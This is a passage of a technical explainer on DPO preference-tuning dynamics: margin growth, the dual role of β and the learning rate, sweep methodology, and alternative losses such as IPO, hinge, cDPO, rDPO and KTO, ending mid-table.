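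Language models aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extended the theorem to networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that once the loss of such a network is small enough, the loss goes to zero and the direction of the parameters converges.

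The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but it may not be a maximum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) compares this to reaching a point with zero gradient without knowing whether it is a minimum. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result to networks with residual connections, which most language models have, but its proof uses the exponential loss and requires the network to be nearly homogeneous and to separate the data strongly.

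These theorems describe the limit of very long training, but a DPO run often makes only a few passes over its data. The margin's slow growth and the dominance of small-margin pairs probably still apply to short runs, because both come from the pair weight falling roughly as e^(−u). There is much less reason to expect a short run to reach a maximum-margin direction.

A growing norm doesn't harm a classifier's accuracy, because the classifier's answer depends only on the sign of its score. A DPO policy, however, generates text, and larger margins mean that its probabilities have moved further from the reference model's. This shift is a drawback of continuing to train the policy for a better direction.

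### Why Adam weakens the slowdown

The growth law assumes plain gradient descent, but *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) calls the Adam optimiser the de facto standard in deep learning. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If all the gradients become ten times smaller and stay that way, the numerator and denominator both shrink tenfold, so the step stays the same size.

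With a single pair and perfect rescaling, u would grow by a constant amount per step. Raising the fitted probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to u, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, so the two stages would take about the same number of steps. Under plain gradient descent, the later stage takes ten times as many steps as the earlier one.

For linear models, Nacson et al. (2019) prove in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that increasing the step size to compensate for vanishing gradients improves the convergence rate from 1/log t to log t/√t.

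The rescaling is imperfect. Adam's running averages include older, larger gradients, which keep the steps smaller for a while after the gradients shrink. When gradients from different batches point in different directions, their average is small compared with their typical size, which also shortens the steps.

Adam also adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so gradients well below ε do produce smaller steps. The default in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is 10⁻⁸. In Kruzhilov's runs, the average gradient per parameter started at about 0.008β, or 0.0008 at β = 0.1. If the gradients from all the pairs shrank at the same rate, u would have to reach about 12 before they were as small as ε. So at ordinary values of β, ε does little to slow a DPO run.

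The limiting direction also depends on the optimiser. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the direction that maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight, rather than relative to the length of w. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), this holds when ε is zero, but with a fixed positive ε Adam approaches the same direction as gradient descent. Batch size can also matter. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step reaches the gradient-descent direction even without ε.

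Adam can't even out the pairs' weights, because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch. A pair with a weight of 0.018 still contributes much less to the update than one with a weight of 0.88.

### Late training and mislabelled pairs

That imbalance can be large. Suppose 50 of a dataset's 1,000 pairs have the wrong response marked as preferred. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the mislabelled pairs account for 5% of the total weight. Suppose training then reaches u = 4 on the correctly labelled pairs and u = −2 on the mislabelled ones, which the model still ranks against their labels.

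| Label | Pairs | u | Weight of each | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 950 | 4 | 0.018 | 17.1 | 28% |
| Wrong | 50 | −2 | 0.881 | 44.0 | 72% |

If the correct pairs reached u = 6, the mislabelled pairs' share would rise to 95%. These shares of the weight match shares of the gradient only if g is similar across pairs and the gradients within each group point in similar directions. Even so, late training depends mostly on pairs the model still gets wrong.

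How the margins change next depends on whether the model can tell the mislabelled pairs from the others. Suppose it can't because a single feature determines every margin, giving correct pairs a margin of u and mislabelled pairs a margin of −u. The gradients from the two groups then oppose each other and cancel at u = 2.94, the margin that best fits a preference shared by 95% of judges.

A large model can often find details that distinguish the mislabelled pairs, and then it can fit them as well. Under the growth law, raising u from −2 to 0 takes a ct of 2.9, while raising it from 4 to 6 takes 351. Once the model can separate the wrong labels from the rest, it can therefore memorise them in a small fraction of the time it needs to increase its confidence in the correct ones.

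A pair with a high weight may be mislabelled, or it may be correctly labelled but hard, for example when the rejected response is fluent but contains one subtle factual error. Developers usually want the model to learn from hard pairs, but the loss gives them the same weight as mislabelled pairs with the same u.

### A common slip about the gradient

Some papers state that the DPO gradient vanishes whenever the margin is large, in either direction. Wang (2026), in *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization*, gives the size of the gradient as βσ(1 − σ), which is never more than β/4 and goes to zero at both ends. But σ(1 − σ) is the slope of σ, and the loss contains log σ. By the chain rule,

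d/du log σ(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) / σ(u) = 1 − σ(u).

When the model orders a pair correctly, the two expressions nearly agree. At u = 4, σ(1 − σ) is 0.0177 and the true pair weight is 0.0180. At u = −4, σ(1 − σ) is still 0.0177, but the true weight is 0.982. Wang is right that the gradient fades for confident, correctly ordered pairs, but someone who applied the formula to mislabelled pairs would wrongly conclude that they stop affecting training. Wang also uses σ(1 − σ) correctly in the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes.

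*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct pair weight and proves that a prompt's gradient is small if the model's preference probabilities for that prompt are all close to 0.5. This result is easy to misread because the proof averages over pairs that the policy itself generates. Either response in such a pair is equally likely to be the chosen one, so the contributions largely cancel. In a labelled pair the roles are fixed, so this cancellation does not occur, and a fitted probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5.

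When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the standard DPO loss is 0.693 and each pair has a weight of 0.5, which is higher than the weight of any correctly ordered pair later in training. Cho writes in *Continued musing on DPO* that the loss is close to zero at this point and the model learns very little, but that is true of the hinge loss he analyses, which is exactly zero for any pair with u of at least 0.

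### Three meanings of "converged"

People use "converged" to mean that the loss is flat, that the gradient is negligible, or that the model is as good as it will get. A DPO run can reach any of these states without the others.

The margin can keep growing substantially while the loss curve looks flat. Between ct = 103 and ct = 1,005, the loss on a pair falls from 0.010 to 0.001, which is barely visible on a plot that starts at 0.693, but at β = 0.1, Δ rises from 46 to 69. Kruzhilov points out that the loss keeps pushing the margin upward with no finite stopping point, and attributes plateaus to shrinking pair weights, random noise, a decaying learning rate and the limited length of the run. If the curve flattens only because the learning rate has reached zero, it would have flattened whatever the margin was.

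When the gradient is negligible, plain gradient descent barely changes the model, but Adam's steps are not necessarily small. The gradient can be small because the pair weights are all small (saturation), because large contributions from conflicting pairs cancel, or because β is small. In the example where both groups depend on one feature, the contributions cancel at u = 2.94, so the gradient is zero although each mislabelled pair still has a weight of 0.95.

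The model's quality can peak before or after either of these points. The image classifier of Soudry and colleagues kept improving long after its training loss was close to zero. A DPO policy may get worse while its loss falls if probability moves to responses outside the preference data. Finding the best checkpoint therefore requires evaluating the model's outputs separately.

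## Setting β and the learning rate

When the best-fitting margin is infinite, the margins a run reaches depend on its settings, especially β and the learning rate. β is hard to set because it affects training in two ways.

### The two jobs of β

For one pair, the slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −β(1 − σ(βΔ)), where 1 − σ(βΔ) is the pair weight. The β inside the sigmoid sets how quickly the pair weight falls as Δ grows. The weight falls to 0.018 at Δ = 40 when β = 0.1, but not until Δ = 400 when β = 0.01. The β in front multiplies the whole gradient. At the start of training, when every pair weight is 0.5, the slope has a size of 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01.

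These effects work against each other. Under plain gradient descent, β = 0.1 pushes the two responses apart harder than β = 0.01 until Δ reaches about 31. Beyond that, β = 0.01 pushes harder, by a factor of about 14 at Δ = 60. In general, a small increase in β strengthens the push on pairs with u below 1.28 and weakens it on pairs above that value.

This helps explain why researchers describe β in contradictory ways. The usual reading comes from the RLHF objective, where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) follow it in *β-DPO*, writing that lower values lead to aggressive updates and higher values to conservative ones. *SP²DPO* (2026) describes the opposite, with a larger β enforcing stronger updates and a smaller one keeping the policy closer to the reference model. The usual reading matches β's effect on the margin at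 which a pair saturates, while the opposite reading matches its effect on the size of early updates.

β also has a statistical meaning. The standard derivation assumes that the noise in judges' choices has a scale of 1. Kruzhilov lets the scale be s and writes λ for the price of KL divergence, and the coefficient in the DPO loss becomes β = λ/s. If λ = 0.1 and s = 2, for example, β is 0.05. The labels determine only the ratio, so a sweep over β can't show whether a low value works well because the judges are noisy or because movement should be cheap.

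### A model of where training stops

Kruzhilov combines the two effects in a simple model. Suppose that training on a pair effectively ends when the size of the slope falls to a tolerance τ. This number stands for all the practical limits that halt a real run, such as noise in the gradients. The pair then stops where

βσ(−βΔ) = τ.

Writing out the sigmoid gives 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ, and therefore

Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

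The slope is largest at the start, when its size is β/2. If β is 2τ or less, a range Kruzhilov calls the dead zone, the slope is within the tolerance τ from the first step and the pair never moves.

Above 2τ, the final Δ rises with β, reaches a peak and then declines. To find the peak, write v = β/τ − 1 and set the derivative of Δ to zero. This gives log v = 1 + 1/v, which has the solution v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ. The fitted preference probability at the stopping point is 1 − τ/β. With τ = 0.0006, the model predicts:

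| β | Fitted probability | Final u | Final Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 420 |
| 0.00275 (peak) | 0.78 | 1.28 | 460 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 2.75 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 5.11 | 51 |

As β increases from 0.002 to 0.1, the fitted probability rises from 0.70 to 0.994, but Δ shrinks by a factor of about eight, so the run with the higher fitted probability has changed the policy much less.

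In this model, the learning rate affects the final Δ through τ, the slope below which training stalls. Each step changes Δ in proportion to the learning rate times the slope, so if training stalls when that change falls below a fixed size, doubling the learning rate halves τ. At β = 0.1, this raises the final Δ only from 51 to 58. At β = 0.001, it takes the run out of the dead zone and raises the final Δ from 0 to about 850.

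### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov compared the model with real runs by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 at 14 values of β. The runs used plain gradient descent, batches of 24 pairs and six passes through the data. To estimate the KL divergence, Kruzhilov sampled eight responses to each of 256 held-out prompts. Seven of the 14 settings show the pattern:

| β | Mean Δ on held-out pairs | KL per token |
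|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 0.02 |

Both columns rise to a peak and then fall, as the model predicts. Near the peak, the measured margins are only about a third of the predicted ones, which Kruzhilov expected because the formula describes a single idealised pair. The results support the shape of the curve, but they don't independently test where it peaks, because τ (about 0.0006) was estimated from the same sweep.

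The dead zone fits the measurements less well. It predicts that the policy won't move at β = 0.001, but the KL there reached 0.35 per token, more than the 0.29 at β = 0.02. The growth law for one pair has no tolerance, yet it also produces a peak, because training runs out of steps. It gives a Δ of 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001, close to the measured 16 and 28. A very small β therefore seems to slow training rather than stop it.

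Above the peak, raising β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as is usually assumed. Every increase from 0.0025 to 0.3 lowered the KL, and common settings such as 0.1 are in this range. But the peak moves with the learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, the model predicts a peak near β = 0.03, so lowering β from there to 0.01 would also keep the policy closer to the reference model.

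### Equal losses, different policies

The loss on a pair depends on β and the log-ratio margin Δ only through their product, so runs with different margins can have the same loss. The loss is 0.313 with β = 0.01 and Δ = 100, and also with β = 0.02 and Δ = 50. When β differs between runs, the run with the larger margin can also have the higher loss. With β = 0.001 and Δ = 100 the loss is 0.644, while with β = 0.1 and Δ = 20 it is 0.127.

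Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B in two sets of runs, using plain gradient descent for six passes over UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training pairs. One set used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used β = 0.02 with a learning rate of 0.0005. Each result is an average over four random seeds.

| Measure | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
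| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |

In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and we use the length-corrected win rate. IFEval uses programs to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. The policies with β = 0.01 had moved about three times as far in KL and scored nearly 14 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, but the loss curves showed almost no sign of either difference.

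The curves nearly coincide because the learning rate times β is the same in both settings. At first Δ grows at about the same speed in both, so u = βΔ grows faster with β = 0.02. The pairs in those runs also saturate sooner, and as their growth slows, the runs with β = 0.01 catch up in u. By then Δ is about twice as large in the β = 0.01 runs.

Matching the product doesn't always make the curves coincide. On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset of conversations, validation losses at β = 0.005 and β = 0.015 differed by up to 0.03. On HelpSteer3, validation losses at β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 were within 0.003 of each other, but the runs' KL differed about tenfold.

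### A loss without the extra factor of β

Kruzhilov proposes a normalised loss that removes β's effect on the size of the gradient:

(−log σ(βΔ) − log 2)/β.

Dividing the DPO loss by β makes its slope with respect to Δ equal to −(1 − σ(βΔ)), which starts at −0.5 for any β. The value of β still determines the Δ at which a pair saturates. If training stops when the slope's magnitude falls to τ, the final margin is (1/β) log(1/τ − 1), so a smaller β always lets the policy move further, with no dead zone or peak.

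The normalised loss subtracts a constant from the standard DPO loss and divides by β, so both losses have the same optimum. Under plain gradient descent, they also give the same updates if the normalised run's learning rate is β times the standard one. Kruzhilov therefore doesn't claim that the normalised loss trains better models. In eight matched pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates averaged 54.7% for standard DPO and 55.5% for the normalised loss, and the difference was not statistically significant.

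Normalising the loss helps with tuning and monitoring. The two runs with a standard loss of 0.313 have normalised losses of −38 and −19, which shows that their Δ differs. But the normalised loss doesn't measure the margin directly, because it also depends on β. At Δ = 100, it is −38 with β = 0.01 and −28 with β = 0.02.

As β approaches zero, the normalised loss becomes −Δ/2. Every pair then keeps its full weight no matter how large its margin grows. Kruzhilov found training with this loss less stable than training with a positive β.

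### What changes under AdamW

All of Kruzhilov's runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full model. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and the main sweeps used plain gradient descent. Using AdamW instead changes the result considerably.

Adam rescales the gradient, which cancels the factor β in front of it. Kruzhilov calculates that β cancels almost completely between 0.01 and 0.2. For Qwen3-4B at the start of training, β would have to be as small as about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Adam's constant ε to halve the step size.

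At ordinary settings under AdamW, the usual interpretation holds: the learning rate largely controls how fast Δ grows at first, and β controls where the pairs saturate. Losses at different values of β still aren't comparable, because the loss formula itself depends on β, whichever optimiser is used.

*GroupDPO* (2026) offers some support from a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on groups of eight responses with a related loss and an additional likelihood term. With β = 2, the average score on six mathematics tests fell from 50.6 at step 500 to 46.5 at the end of training. With β = 10, it fell from 51.2 at step 600 to 50.4 at the end. Without the likelihood term, the run with β = 2 ended with a score of zero on all six tests. The larger β limited the damage from continued training, as the usual reading would suggest, but this is indirect evidence about standard DPO because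 the loss is group-wise.

### How sensitive results are to the two settings

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test of both settings under AdamW. The researchers trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for one pass over about 259,000 pairs. They trained each model with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04), plus some extra settings. They scored the trained models on four chat benchmarks and seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

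For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would be expected to win 84.5% of comparisons against the worst. With its best settings, DPO raised the starting model's rating by 176 points, while the worst settings lowered it.

Good settings didn't transfer reliably between models or datasets. On the chat benchmarks, the best learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the smallest model and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the three largest. When the researchers switched to UltraFeedback, the settings that had been best for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models became the worst of the nine. The new best settings used a higher learning rate and a higher β, both at the edge of the grid, so the true optimum may lie beyond it.

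Mahadik and colleagues found that validation loss was a poor guide to choosing settings. On a regret scale from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst, choosing the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. Even when they compared learning rates only within the same β, which removes the scale problem Kruzhilov describes, the correlation between lower loss and better overall scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. The scale of β is therefore only part of why selecting runs by loss works poorly. Each setting had only one training seed, so some of this variation may be noise.

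### Changing β during training

Wu and colleagues argue that no single β suits a whole dataset. They tested pairs from HH-RLHF, where both responses are often reasonable, and a second set in which they replaced each rejected response with output from a small language model, which made the pairs easier to tell apart. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but raising β improved the win rate on the easier pairs.

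Their method, β-DPO, adjusts β for each batch:

β_batch = [1 + α(M − M₀)]β₀.

Here β₀ is the base value, typically 0.1, M is the batch's average scaled margin at β₀, and M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches. The constant α sets how strongly β adjusts. With α = 0.5, a batch whose margin is 0.4 above the running average gets β = 0.12. The method also filters out pairs with unusually large or small margins, since these may be uninformative or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues set β per batch because setting it separately for every pair made training unstable.

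The higher β is meant to make updates on easy pairs more cautious. Because β also multiplies the gradient, raising it has this effect only for pairs with u above about 1.28. In a batch with smaller margins, raising β increases the gradient, even if those margins are above the running average.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a later test in which β-DPO beat standard DPO in 57.6% of comparisons with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. This is mildly encouraging, but with 224 prompts and one training seed, the advantage could easily be several points larger or smaller.

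### Published settings and length normalisation

Published values of β differ by a factor of hundreds, largely because developers use different versions of the loss. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, uses a length-normalised loss that it credits to the Tülu 3 team. This loss divides each response's log-ratio by its token count before subtracting one from the other.

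If both responses have L tokens, the scaled margin becomes u = (β/L)Δ. Olmo 3's β of 5 then corresponds to a standard β of 0.025 for 200-token responses and 0.005 for 1,000-token responses. For responses of ordinary length, it therefore allows larger changes in Δ than the common β of 0.1, although it looks far more conservative without this conversion.

When the chosen and rejected responses differ in length, no single factor converts β between the standard and length-normalised losses. Suppose a 100-token chosen response has lost 10 in log-probability and a 400-token rejected response has lost 40. In the standard loss, Δ is 30, so with β = 0.1 the pair has u = 3 and a low weight. Both responses have lost 0.1 per token, so the length-normalised u is zero and the pair keeps a weight of 0.5.

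| Source | Model or task | Loss | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 7B Think | length-normalised | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| *Olmo 3* | 32B Think | length-normalised | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| *Olmo 3* | 7B Instruct | length-normalised | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mahadik and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, best on chat | standard | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The Olmo 3 team kept β fixed and swept the learning rate and the amount of data, because performance improved up to a point that depended on the task and then declined. The learning rates they chose differ by a factor of 14 between models with the same β. *WildTrace* (2026) reran the Olmo 3 7B Instruct stage with the same β and learning rate for one pass, in batches of 32 pairs. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses β = 5 with the length-normalised loss for the older OLMo 2 7B, but sums the log-probabilities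 in its standard DPO runs.

The choice of β and learning rate can matter less on a smaller task. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tuned the learning rate first and then β for a model that detects paraphrases. A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.2 worked best, but results differed only modestly across the values tried. Tuning one setting at a time can miss good combinations when the two interact, so Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching over both together.

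### Running a sweep

A sweep should compare policies on how far they have moved and how good their answers are. The procedure below draws on the methods of Kruzhilov and of Mahadik and colleagues.

1. Start from a recipe with the same version of the loss, or convert β using the typical response length. Treat the result as the centre of a search.
2. Vary the learning rate and β together, for example with three values of each. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.
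3. At every checkpoint, compute Δ on the same held-out pairs. For the standard loss, this means dividing the logged reward margin by β. Record the median as well as the mean, because a few pairs can have enormous margins. At β = 0.0025 in the HelpSteer3 sweep, the mean was 152 but the median was 87.
4. Estimate the KL divergence per token from responses sampled from the policy. Kruzhilov's protocol requires 2,048 responses per checkpoint.
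5. After 20–30% of training, score the models' answers and drop the clearly weak settings. For Mahadik and colleagues, the overall ranking at 30% had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final one, so it is safer to keep several candidates than only the leader.
6. Plot the scores against KL. Use several chat benchmarks, and check separately for losses in other abilities. If two settings score about the same, prefer the one with the lower KL, and repeat the finalists with another random seed.

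Kruzhilov also computes a validation loss with β fixed at 1 for every run, using the policy's log-probabilities without the reference model. This puts the runs on one scale, but it still doesn't measure quality. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the lowest losses came from the runs with the largest margins and the highest KL.

Measuring KL can reveal differences between runs early in training. In the UltraFeedback comparison, after half a pass through the data, KL per token was already 0.47 in the runs with β = 0.01, compared with 0.15 in those with β = 0.02.

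## Choosing a loss that stops at a finite margin

β and the learning rate control how quickly a DPO margin grows, but when a pair has only one label, a larger margin always lowers the loss. To give the margin a finite target, one has to change either the loss or the labels.

### One family of losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of losses, GPO, that includes DPO. The loss for a pair is f(u), where u is the scaled margin βΔ and f slopes downward at u = 0. DPO uses f(u) = −log σ(u). Choosing f is the same problem as choosing a loss for a binary classifier, which statisticians have studied for decades, so Tang and colleagues could take other losses in the family from that literature.

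Gradient descent raises u where the slope f′(u) is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive. If the slope reaches zero at some u, the pair stops contributing to the gradient when its margin Δ equals u/β.

The function f doesn't have to come from the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is always the optimal RLHF policy for the reward function that minimises the same f on reward differences. Changing f therefore changes the reward but preserves DPO's link between policies and rewards. IPO and the hinge loss replace the Bradley-Terry likelihood with a different f, while label smoothing and soft labels keep the likelihood and change the target labels.

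### IPO and the hinge loss

Azar and colleagues derive IPO from an objective that replaces the Bradley-Terry score with the probability that a response beats another response drawn from the data. The policy maximises the average of this probability minus β times the KL divergence. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the optimal Δ can't exceed 1/β. DPO's reward difference is the log-odds of the preference, which is unbounded. On that scale, raising a preference from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91.

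To turn this objective into a loss, Azar and colleagues count each recorded comparison twice. Read from the chosen response's side, the outcome is 1 and the target for Δ is 1/β. Read from the rejected response's side, the outcome is 0 and the target is 0. The sum of the two squared errors is lowest halfway between the targets, so up to a constant factor the loss is

(Δ − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, the target is Δ = 5. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is 2(Δ − 5), which is −10 at the start of training, 0 at the target and +10 at Δ = 10. IPO therefore lowers a margin above the target as strongly as it raises one the same distance below it.

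Tang and colleagues write the same loss as (βΔ − 1)², with a target of 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1. Their β is twice Azar and colleagues' β for the same target, so it helps to check which formula the code uses before copying a published value. Unless stated otherwise, β for IPO here follows Azar and colleagues' convention, in which the target is 1/(2β).

If a share p of judges prefers the first response, IPO's best margin Δ is (2p − 1)/(2β), which is proportional to the judges' net agreement. With β = 0.1, the best margin is 3 for p = 0.8 and 4.9 for p = 0.99, compared with 13.9 and 46 for DPO. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that IPO can also be read as fitting a soft label of σ(1/2) = 0.62 with a squared error on the log-odds. Under this reading, IPO stops once the fitted preference probability reaches 0.62.

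*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for noisy data because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. The pair's target is bounded, but its gradient is not. In DPO, a pair's gradient weight starts at 0.5 and can at most double, whereas an IPO pair at Δ = −40 has nine times its starting weight. IPO is still often safer in practice, since it keeps most margins near its target and a mislabelled pair is more likely to sit near Δ = −5, where its weight is twice the starting value.

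The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), comes from support vector machines. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses it together with a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out. The slope is −1 until u = 1 and zero afterwards, so at β = 0.1 the loss pushes Δ up with constant strength until it reaches 10, then stops. Unlike IPO, the hinge loss doesn't reduce a margin that has passed its target.

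The hinge loss also doesn't reflect how strongly judges agree, since the best u is 1 whether 51% or 99% of them prefer the first response. With a truncated squared loss, max(0, 1 − u)², the best u is 2p − 1 when judges disagree, where p is the fraction who prefer the first response. When they are unanimous, the gradient is zero once u reaches 1.

Tang and colleagues also consider two losses whose slopes don't reach zero at any finite u, the exponential loss e^(−u) and the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^u)². The Savage loss isn't convex, although they present the whole family as convex, because it stays between 0 and 1 for every u. Being bounded also makes it resistant to outliers. At u = −4 its slope is only −0.035, while DPO's is −0.982.

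### Label smoothing and its unbiased relative

Conservative DPO (cDPO) keeps the Bradley-Terry likelihood but assumes that each label has a probability ε of being wrong. The loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u).

A pair with one label then has the same optimal margin as a pair on which a fraction 1 − ε of judges agree, u = log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, the margin stops growing at u = 2.2, or Δ = 22 at β = 0.1, and the loss levels off at 0.325 instead of approaching zero. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) note in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* that TRL, a popular training library, implements this loss with ε = 0 as the default.

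Because −log σ(−u) equals u − log σ(u), the cDPO loss simplifies to

−log σ(u) + εu.

Label-smoothed DPO adds a penalty of ε per unit of margin to the DPO loss. Past the stopping point, the gradient pulling the margin back is therefore at most ε, which is much gentler than IPO's.

Robust DPO (rDPO) starts from the same assumption about wrong labels but tries to undo their effect. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, describe it as an unbiased estimator of the loss on clean labels that requires the noise rate in advance. To be unbiased, the loss has to average out to the clean DPO loss when a share ε of the labels flips. The solution is

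[−(1 − ε) log σ(u) + ε log σ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε) = −log σ(u) − εu/(1 − 2ε).

rDPO's extra term has the opposite sign to cDPO's, so on a pair with one label rDPO still diverges, and faster than DPO. With ε = 0.1, the slope of its loss is always steeper than −0.125, so the loss falls without limit. Under the growth law for a single pair, DPO reaches u = 6.9 after ct = 1,005, while rDPO reaches about 128.

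The correction makes more sense when many pairs share features. Suppose the true preference is certain, but 10% of the labels are wrong and the model can't distinguish them from the correct ones. DPO stops at u = 2.2, which fits the 90% majority. cDPO with ε = 0.1 discounts the labels a second time and stops at u = 1.5. rDPO recovers the clean loss on average, so it keeps increasing u. This is appropriate for learning the true preference but doesn't limit the margin.

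### Soft labels, ties and unpaired feedback

cDPO gives every pair the same target, even though some preferences are much clearer than others. If the dataset includes ratings, each pair can have its own soft label p̂, and the loss −p̂ log σ(u) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−u) then stops at u = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). Margin matching preference optimisation (MMPO) computes p̂ by putting the quality gap through the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the target margin proportional to the gap. If one point of rating counts as one unit of u, responses rated 8.5 and 7 get a target of u = 1.5, or Δ = 15 at β = 0.1.

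Geometric averaging also uses soft labels but puts them inside the sigmoid, giving the loss −log σ((2p̂ − 1)u). A pair with p̂ = 0.8 behaves like a DPO pair with β reduced to 60% of its value. Its margin grows more slowly at first, but no finite margin minimizes the loss.

Cao and colleagues estimate soft labels during training. Their method, RE-PO, gives each annotator a reliability η and combines it with the policy's own fitted probability to estimate the chance w that a label is correct. In log-odds, this works out as

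log(w/(1 − w)) = u + log(η/(1 − η)).

For η = 0.9, the target is always 2.2 above the current u, so the pair never reaches it. RE-PO's benefit is on labels the policy strongly disagrees with, where it pushes less than DPO does (0.12 compared with 0.98 at u = −4). For an annotator with η above 0.5, the formula only weakens the push on a noisy label, although Cao and colleagues write that the update flips towards the true preference. They report gains of up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 when they add the method to existing losses, including DPO and IPO.

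By some estimates, 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets are corrupted or inconsistent. Using those rates directly as ε in cDPO would put the stopping margin at u = 1.39 for 20% and u = 0.41 for 40%. That difference is large, and few developers have measured the rate in their own data.

Some pairs have no real winner. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, found a pair in UltraFeedback in which GPT-4 had rated both answers 8.5, yet the dataset marked one as chosen. They add ties to the Bradley-Terry model by requiring a lead of α before a judge states a preference:

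P(first preferred) = σ(u − α), P(second preferred) = σ(−u − α).

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With the paper's setting of α = 0.5, two equally good responses tie 24% of the time. The loss for a tied pair is lowest at u = 0, and at u = 2 it has a slope of 0.74, which pulls the margin back toward zero. DPO would treat one of the two responses as the winner and keep widening the margin. Pairs with a clear preference still have no finite target, and their weight at u = 2 is 0.18, up from 0.12 under DPO.

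Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs, of which up to 30% were ties. Their method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO. It suits datasets with many near-equal pairs, but margins can still grow without limit.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses that users have marked as good or bad, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it needs no pairs. KTO passes each response's implicit reward, measured from a reference point, through a sigmoid and trains the policy to raise the result for good responses and lower it for bad ones. This objective has no finite stopping point. *AMaPO* (2025) gives the weight of each response in the gradient as σ(1 − σ), times a constant for its class. Some papers wrongly give this expression for DPO, but it is correct for KTO. The weight shrinks both for responses that the policy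 already handles well and for those it gets badly wrong, so KTO tends to learn little from outliers.

### Stopping margins at β = 0.1

The table applies to a pair with a single label and uses ε = 0.1.

| Loss | Slope in u | Stops at u | Stops at Δ | Beyond that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −(1 − σ(u)) | never | never | – |
| IPO, target 1/(2β) | 2(u − 0.5)* | 0.5 | 5 | pulls back, harder with distance |
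| IPO, target 1/β | 2(u − 1) | 1 | 10 | pulls back, harder with distance |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 below u = 1 | 1 | 10 | no push |
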